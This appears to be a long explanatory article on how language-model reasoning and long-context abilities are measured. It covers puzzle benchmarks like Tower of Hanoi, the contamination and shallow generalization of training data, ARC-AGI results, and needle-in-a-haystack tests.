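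## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles of adjustable size

A tester can use a puzzle that comes in any size instead of planting strings in a test set or hiding the test set from developers. A larger puzzle has the same rules, so a model that fails on it may only have memorized the answers to small ones. But a larger puzzle also has a longer answer, and a model that knows the procedure may still make a mistake in writing it out. A well-known dispute in 2025 was largely about which of these explained the failures of the models tested.

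### Four puzzles from Apple

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may not rest on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves.

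In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models this puzzle and three others. The team was at Apple, and several members had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its counterpart V3, which doesn't reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to list every move. A simulator checked the list, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

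| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks | 2^N − 1 moves | About 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
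| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks, as in Blocksworld | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks or fewer |

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds scored zero at large sizes. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first used more reasoning tokens, but they used fewer as their accuracy approached zero, even though they were mostly well below their output limits. This drop was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

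Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy on Hanoi collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. If the models had already learned the algorithm, though, supplying it shouldn't have helped much. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no real improvement. But their pseudocode for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so this second experiment doesn't test execution alone.

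### Small errors in long answers

If a model gets each move right with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes a puzzle of M moves with probability p^M. The table shows this probability for Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

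A model could therefore know the procedure perfectly, make each move with 99.9% accuracy, and still fail nearly every time with twelve disks. Lawsen (2025) made this calculation for tokens instead of moves in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment published the same month as the Apple paper and written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen didn't think the formula described an unavoidable limit, because a model can notice that an answer is getting too long and change its approach.

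Compounding of occasional errors can't explain the failures on River Crossing. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time. To succeed only 5% of the time, it would have to get nearly one move in four wrong, which is too many to be occasional errors. The models had probably misunderstood the rules or failed to find a solution. In one published example with only two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly suspected that a legal crossing broke the rules.

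The formula also fits the Hanoi results only loosely. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which implies an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, but Claude was nearly perfect on it. Claude also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles, though with a lot of random variation. So the error rate probably rises with the number of disks, or the errors are not independent.

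### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

Lawsen's other objections were about the design of the tests. The most damaging was that the original study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These have no solution, so any model that tried them was certain to score zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes, and they point out that the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

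The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimated that a Hanoi move takes 10 tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write 64,000, which rules out 13 disks, but eight disks need only about 2,600. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models write out the complete list of moves at every step, which would put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that models don't.

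The corrected comment argues instead that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model stopped its list "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some of the fall in token use, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves that the simulator found near the start of the solutions. The collapse also remained when Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

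Lawsen then asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Their success is good evidence that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could work it out themselves, since programs for Hanoi are standard teaching examples. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point to explain why they did not allow tools.

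In the November 2025 revision of their paper, they also tested whether the collapse came from sampling tokens at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so it always chose the most probable token. It failed completely on Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of these and collapsed at nine disks. In Blocks World, it failed at four blocks, where it had solved 44.1% of the puzzles with sampling.

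The collapse therefore persists without sampling, but this doesn't refute the argument about compounding errors. A model's most probable token can also be wrong, and these errors accumulate over hundreds of moves just as random ones do. The Blocks World result also suggests that temperature zero made R1 worse, so that setting may not be a fair test of what the model can do.

### The replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro

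In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To avoid the problem of output length, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

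The first result shows that output length was not the main obstacle in Hanoi. It doesn't rule out compounding errors, because the model still had to make 255 correct moves in total, and a mistake in any prompt ended the attempt.

In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four when the test included only solvable puzzles. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The 100-pair puzzle is easier because it has a simple solution in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no crossing can break the rules. This takes 197 crossings, not many fewer than the 255 moves of eight-disk Hanoi, so length alone did not make the model fail. Difficulty also depends on how much the solver has to keep track of between moves and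 how hard a solution is to find.

### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

The Apple version of Hanoi had only one puzzle at each size, so all 25 attempts at a given size were at the same puzzle. Many web pages give the solution, at least for small numbers of disks. A model could have memorized the moves for three, four and five disks and failed at eight because it had never seen that solution. Hanoi is therefore a weak test of whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, although Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination.

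In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generate Hanoi puzzles with random peg labels and starting positions, so that models can't simply recall a complete list of moves. They also limit the number of disks so that the answer fits within each model's output limit. The general procedure is still familiar to models, but they regard learning it from similar problems as real learning, not contamination.

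Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated execution from memory more directly. They numbered ten disks in random order instead of by size, so a memorized list of moves would be wrong. They gave the model a rule for choosing the disk to move at each step and asked for the first c moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all showed the same collapse as c grew. Since the prompt supplied the rule, neither the lack of a memorized list nor ignorance of the procedure can explain the collapse.

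Raju and Netrapalli argue that small errors in attention build up over the text and cause a wrong token only when they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, the rate at which errors build up, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)).

The table compares this formula, with r = 0.0001, to independent errors. Both columns are illustrations, set to agree at 100 moves.

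| Moves | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

The last column stays near 100% and then drops steeply, much like the published results. So accuracy can collapse suddenly without any sudden change in how the model works. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors fits their data poorly, while their own formula fits most of the eight tasks they tried. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines, so the good fit is only weak evidence for their account of what goes wrong inside the model.

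To see which moves fail, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, showing the model only the current position. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. Voting can correct errors this rare. If the system samples answers for each move until one leads by five votes, and the votes are independent, an 8% error rate falls to about 1 in 200,000. A model could then complete all 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle about 98% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé cite a 2025 study by Meyerson and colleagues that used this approach to solve a Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without an error.

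Voting did not work for large Checker Jumping puzzles, because on a few steps the models gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. In the usual mistake, the model chose the right move but miscopied the board, leaving out or adding a checker in a long row of the same color. In Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most errors were in choosing the move, even though the prompt gave the strategy. So a model that can state a procedure may still misapply it occasionally.

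For the difficult steps, Pushkin and Abbé had the model write several moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, then combined the answers. With this method, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved 80% of Checker Jumping puzzles with 17 checkers of each color, which take 323 moves. The 2025 models' accuracy had collapsed at 24 moves. The newer model received a good strategy and many attempts at each step, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that much of the difficulty was in execution.

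The Hanoi results mostly measured how long a model could carry out a known procedure without a mistake. River Crossing with three pairs mostly measured whether it could understand the rules and find a solution. Checker Jumping probably measured both, because the original prompts left the model to search for a solution. A single "collapse of reasoning" is therefore a poor description of the four results, though unreliable execution is a weakness when a long answer must be exactly right.

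### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The models in the Apple study are now well behind the best ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since come close to the best classical planner on renamed planning tasks that included Blocksworld. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

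On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof itself. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without an error.

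Unlike Hanoi, this tests novelty. Claude could have learned many of the ingredients from published mathematics, but no training text contained a proof, because nobody had one. The puzzle sizes at which models failed in 2025 were therefore not a limit on reasoning. It is not a comparable test of execution, because Lean rejects invalid steps and lets the author repair them, whereas a model listing Hanoi moves in a single answer has to catch its own mistakes.

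## Puzzles of a kind the model was trained on

A newly generated puzzle is usually new only in its details, and a model may have been trained on thousands of others from the same generator. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) measured how common such practice is and how much it raises scores. The study mainly used Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, because its training data is public and searchable.

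### Exact and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate looks different but poses the same underlying problem, so a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, includes the task of writing a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this with different code and a different description. A training item is also a semantic duplicate if it poses a more general problem that the same method solves.

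Searching for matching text misses semantic duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues compared embeddings. They embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all its later training data, then found the training items closest to each test item. A Gemini model judged up to 100 close matches per test item in each of five datasets, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs the first accepted.

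| Benchmark | Type of problem | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Logic grids, such as working out who lives in which house | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| MuSR | Stories that require deduction, such as murder mysteries | No duplicates |

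The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores. The team has since fixed the error. Standard filters would have caught few of the semantic duplicates. Together, all the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed 10.9% of the semantic duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

They describe their figures as lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining text and the first judge missed some duplicates. But that judge also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. With 100 candidates per problem and independent errors, even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. The second check would have to cut the error rate to about 0.1% to bring that share below 10%. The CodeForces figure could therefore be too high. When they counted only the closest match,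 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate. The MBPP figure is less likely to be too high, since about 40% of the close matches they sampled were duplicates.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark for each: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows changes in percentage points.

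| Benchmark and starting score | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | New stories with altered details | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased, with clues shuffled and categories replaced | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
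| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The model gained as much on MuSR mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had, so it was not recalling answers. Training on similar text that did not duplicate the test items hardly changed the score, so the topic alone was not enough. The quality of the solutions also mattered, since the fine-tuned model scored 4 to 5 points lower when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

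Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization: the gains extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The gains on new items are well supported for MuSR, but the evidence against transfer is weaker because two of the three related benchmarks were poor choices. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. Only HumanEval is both closely related and suitably difficult, and scores on it rose by nearly 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the flat scores are only weak evidence against transfer.

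A further problem with the ZebraLogic results is that Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, so many in the "unseen" half were not new to it.

These runs used far more concentrated practice than a model would normally get. In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries (500 in all) into 9,500 ordinary training examples. This matched the rate they had estimated for an MBPP exercise, 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items (40% of the closest 0.1%). After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than after clean training, and Qwen3-8B scored 9.9 points higher. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 came from a decline in the clean run, which fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

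They call this dose realistic, but that is true only for a benchmark as ordinary as MBPP, whose elementary Python exercises resemble much other code. The search found nothing like a MuSR mystery in the data.

### New items and new generators

Most contamination tests compare a model's scores on published items with its scores on new items of the same type. That comparison would miss the gains on MuSR, because the model did equally well on seen and unseen mysteries. New mysteries from the same generator should yield the same high score, so the tester would report no contamination.

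Testers can distinguish three outcomes of training by adding problems from a different generator that require similar reasoning but follow other conventions. Spiesberger and colleagues' results include an example of each.

| What the model learned | Training items | New items, same source | New items, different source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | Improves | No change | No change | Exact copies of MBPP |
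| One type of problem | Improves | Improves | No change | MuSR, if TrueDetective is a fair test |
| A broader skill | Improves | Improves | Improves | Semantic duplicates of MBPP |

A low score on the second generator proves little by itself, because its problems may be harder or use an unfamiliar format. It is more informative to compare a model before and after training, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, or to compare two models that do equally well on the first generator. They recommend choosing a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance, though the one they chose for MuSR did not meet this condition.

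### Is practiced skill a learned algorithm?

The middle row of the table is hard to classify. A model that was trained on mysteries from one program and solves new ones from the same program can handle inputs absent from training, as a learned algorithm does. But it may handle only inputs similar to those in training, as a model relying on memorized statistics does.

The argument that the model learned an algorithm is that no stored answer would help it solve a new mystery. Children learn long division from many worked examples, and we don't call it memorization when they solve similar problems on an exam. Srivastava and colleagues took this view of Tower of Hanoi. The learned procedure may be narrow, but a procedure that decodes only shift 13 is also narrow, and it works on any message.

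The argument for memorized statistics is that a model trained on enough puzzles will have seen one similar to any new puzzle, and can answer by adjusting that puzzle's solution. The model can also learn patterns in how a program generates puzzles. The program behind MuSR builds its murder mysteries from facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. A model that learned to check for those three things might solve nearly every mystery the program can generate, but fail on one where both suspects have all three.

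An experiment could partly settle this by withholding a whole region of a generator's output from training, as Maltoni and Ferrara did with a block of sums. For logic grids, a tester could leave out one type of clue, then test the model on puzzles that need it. A model that succeeds has learned something more general than its examples. One that fails was probably relying on similarity to its training puzzles, even if it scores perfectly on random new ones. Testing on larger grids is harder to interpret, because longer solutions also leave more room for mistakes.

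In practice, shallow generalization would be good enough for most users if models were trained on every common task, and developers may be aiming for that. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this aim as valid, but think developers who pursue it should say that they no longer keep training and test data separate. That seems right. Someone who only wants logic grids solved has no reason to care how the model learned, but developers usually report ZebraLogic as a measure of reasoning, and training on logic grids makes it a worse measure.

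### ARC-AGI and the color code

A benchmark can avoid having a single generator if people write every task to be different. *ARC-AGI*, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, works this way. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as human-created. Official scores come from private tasks that developers can't download.

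Even so, the format became familiar. Models receive the grids as arrays of digits, each standing for a color. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that runs the benchmark, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning. Both colors were correct, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colors. The model had recognized the type of problem from its structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with renamed planning domains.

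ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It suspects a new kind of overfitting, in which a model trains on so many similar tasks that little in the private ones is new to it. The organization's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could do this by having a model invent and solve new tasks, checking the solutions automatically, training on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeating the process until there are millions of tasks.

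Knowing the color code is much weaker evidence, because the code is public, along with hundreds of tasks. A model could learn it without any such program of practice, much as a model can learn a canary string from pages that contain no test items. ARC Prize says it cannot tell whether the overfitting was intentional and isn't sure how much the overfitting helped. A tester could measure part of the effect by assigning the digits to different colors throughout a task, which leaves the rule intact in most cases, and checking whether the score falls. If it didn't fall, the model might still have practiced on the general type of task.

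### Games with no instructions

ARC Prize changed the format in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. Human designers made the games by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The games have no instructions or stated goals, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

Several rules were meant to make practice less useful. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones deliberately use mostly different mechanics. The designers also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. They avoided games that reuse a single mechanic at larger sizes, as Tower of Hanoi does.

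The score rewards learning quickly. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model earns about (h/a)² for that level, so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. Later levels count more. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using five times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.3%.

The first scores were at about that level, but the best models have since reached the top of the scale. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers scores up to November 20, 2026.

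| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
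| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Part of the rise comes from a change in the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. The higher figures in the table probably come from the second arrangement. Even 62.7% is over 100 times the best score in May.

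Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on ARC-AGI-2's older, better-known format could explain why Inkling does so well on it and so badly on ARC-AGI-3's games. But the games also require long sequences of decisions, and a model that is good at inferring rules from examples could still lose track during play.

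It is harder to tell how much practice contributed to the leading models' scores. Developers could have trained them on thousands of invented games in the same style. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the benchmark, but it tests the models through an interface that doesn't reveal their training. The tests also send 55 of the private games to the developers' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. Practice on the public games alone doesn't seem to be enough, since ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entrant found that results on them didn't reliably predict the private score.

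GPT-6 Astra does seem to learn during the game. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's rules in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan, and that at its highest effort setting it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Unless the private games leaked, it could not have memorized those rules. But it may have learned how to work out the rules from many similar games, and that procedure may only work on games like these, with fixed rules and a definite way to win.

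## Finding planted facts in long documents

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how a model would do on tasks unlike the benchmark's games. Researchers have studied the same problem for long documents by ranking dozens of models on both synthetic tests and natural tasks, then measuring how well the two rankings agreed.

The best-known synthetic test is needle-in-a-haystack, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester hides an arbitrary sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. In this version, the needle pairs a key with a random value.

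| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Haystack | Thousands of words of unrelated essays |
| Needle, at a random place in the essays | One of the special magic numbers for copper-lantern is: 4817362. |
| Question, at the end | What is the special magic number for copper-lantern mentioned in the text? |
| Correct answer | 4817362 |

If a model correctly reports a seven-digit number planted in a long document, it must have taken the number from the prompt, because there are nine million possibilities. By contrast, it may answer a question about a famous novel from what it learned about the plot in training. But finding the number requires little more than matching the key and copying what follows it, which is what induction heads do.

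### Harder needles

By 2024, most models that accepted long prompts were nearly perfect on this test. To tell them apart, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) wrote *RULER*, which generates harder tasks of any length.

| Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Multiple keys | Find one needle among others that differ only in key and value |
| Multiple values | Report every number attached to the same key |
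| Multiple queries | Report the numbers for several keys |
| Variable tracking | Given X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 in scattered places, list every variable equal to 12345 |
| Word counting | Name the most common words in a long list |
| Question answering | Answer a question from a real paragraph hidden among other real paragraphs |

The study tested 17 models with 500 items per task at each length. All were supposed to handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half scored satisfactorily at that length. A satisfactory score was one higher than Llama2-7B, an older model, got on prompts of 4,000 tokens, so the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

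As prompts grew longer, several models relied more on stored knowledge and less on the prompt. Stored knowledge can't help a model find a random number, but it can help with RULER's question-answering task, which uses published datasets. RULER's average score therefore includes some items that a model could answer from memory.

### Comparing the rankings

In 2024, Howard Yen and colleagues released HELMET, a benchmark that combines synthetic recall tasks with natural ones, such as summarizing long documents and answering questions about them. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* (2025), the team eventually tested 59 models on it. For 35 instruction-trained models, they measured how well scores on the synthetic tasks predicted scores on the natural ones, using prompts of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel.

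They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

| Predictor | In-context learning | Answers with citations | Ranking passages by relevance | Long-document questions | Summarization | Average |
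|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple needle | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RULER, multiple keys | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| RULER, multiple values | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| RULER, all tasks | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HELMET's synthetic recall set | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Questions with real retrieved passages | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

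The simple needle test was the worst predictor of performance on natural tasks, and the recall set was the best synthetic predictor. The recall set combines several harder RULER tasks with a search for one entry in a long list of keys and values. The HELMET team chose its synthetic tasks partly because they correlated well with natural ones, so the 0.77 correlation may be slightly inflated.

Yen and colleagues call simple synthetic tasks poor predictors, but the correlations show that they have some predictive value. If scores followed a normal distribution, a test with a correlation of 0.68 would put about 75% of pairs of models in the right order, and one with 0.77 about 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Later papers sometimes make a stronger claim than these correlations support. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026), for example, cites HELMET for the claim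 that synthetic tests do not predict performance on real tasks at all.

The natural tasks did not predict one another much better than the synthetic tasks did. Summarization had an average correlation of 0.74 with the other four natural tasks in the table, and the synthetic recall set had 0.76 with the same four. Much of this is due to in-context learning, which correlated weakly with everything. Without it, the averages are 0.85 for summarization and 0.80 for the recall set. So part of the problem is that "long-context ability" is several abilities, and no single test, natural or synthetic, would predict them all.

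### Why the simple needle predicted worst

Most models scored either close to 100% or close to zero on the simple needle test, and a test can't rank models that have the same score. If 30 of 35 models were perfect, it could not rank 435 of the 595 possible pairs. Adding distracting needles spread the scores out. The correlation between needle scores and scores on one set of questions about long documents rose from 0.63 for the simple needle to 0.81 for multiple keys.

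These are scores for four of the models at 128,000 tokens. The models are long out of date, but their scores show how little the simple needle test revealed.

| Model | Simple needle | Synthetic recall set | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99.9% | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 90.7% | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 95.2% | 14.0 | 2.9 |
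| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 91.0% | 59.7 | 43.6 |

Three of the models tie on the needle test but differ enormously on the natural tasks. Gemini fails the needle test most of the time but is the best of the four at ranking passages. It scored 91% on the harder recall tasks, so it can find information, and something else about the simple test, such as the answer format, probably caused its failures.

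A needle is also easy to find because it doesn't belong in the surrounding text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a test in which models judge claims that readers wrote about books, makes this objection. A sentence about magic numbers stands out in an essay about start-ups, but the important clause in a contract looks like the others.

### Removing the shared words

In the example at the start of this section, the question and the needle share the word "copper-lantern", so a model can search for that word without understanding either sentence. *NoLiMa* (2025) removes this shortcut by choosing needles that have almost no words in common with the question. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. *NoLiMa* deliberately requires some memorized knowledge, in this case that the opera house is in Dresden, but the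 model still has to get the character's name from the prompt.

GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in short prompts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Because it could make the associations in short prompts, the loss came from having to make them in a long text. In a separate comparison at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.5% on questions that repeated the planted fact's wording and 25.9% on questions that needed two steps of association, such as from the opera house to Dresden and from there to Saxony. Shared words account for only part of this difference, because the second step also adds some difficulty.

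Smaller models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the following accuracy for two unmodified Alibaba models. The second task hides a paragraph containing the answer among other paragraphs.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
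| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

From 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B lost 87% of its score on NoLiMa and 12% on question answering. Testing only question answering would make the model seem to cope well with length. But both models were already weak on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, so they may have lacked some of the associations it requires. The question-answering scores may also include answers from memory. Questions about natural documents probably fall between the two tasks, since they often reuse some of the document's words.

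### Newer evidence

Harder needles have since become easy too. *CoPE* (2026) compared several ways of encoding the position of each token in a long text. All of them scored nearly 100% on RULER's simple and multiple-key needles at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, even though their scores on natural tasks differed significantly. In 2024, the multiple-key test had separated models well. On another synthetic task, a search for numbers, every method scored about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so that task did not distinguish the methods either.

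*LongForge* (2026) found a milder version of this when it compared two sets of training data on two small models. The better set raised the two models' scores by less than 1.6 points on RULER, but by 2.7 and 3.0 points on HELMET and 4.2 and 5.5 on LooGLE, a benchmark of long natural documents. It mainly helped the models combine information rather than find it, which a retrieval test could hardly measure.

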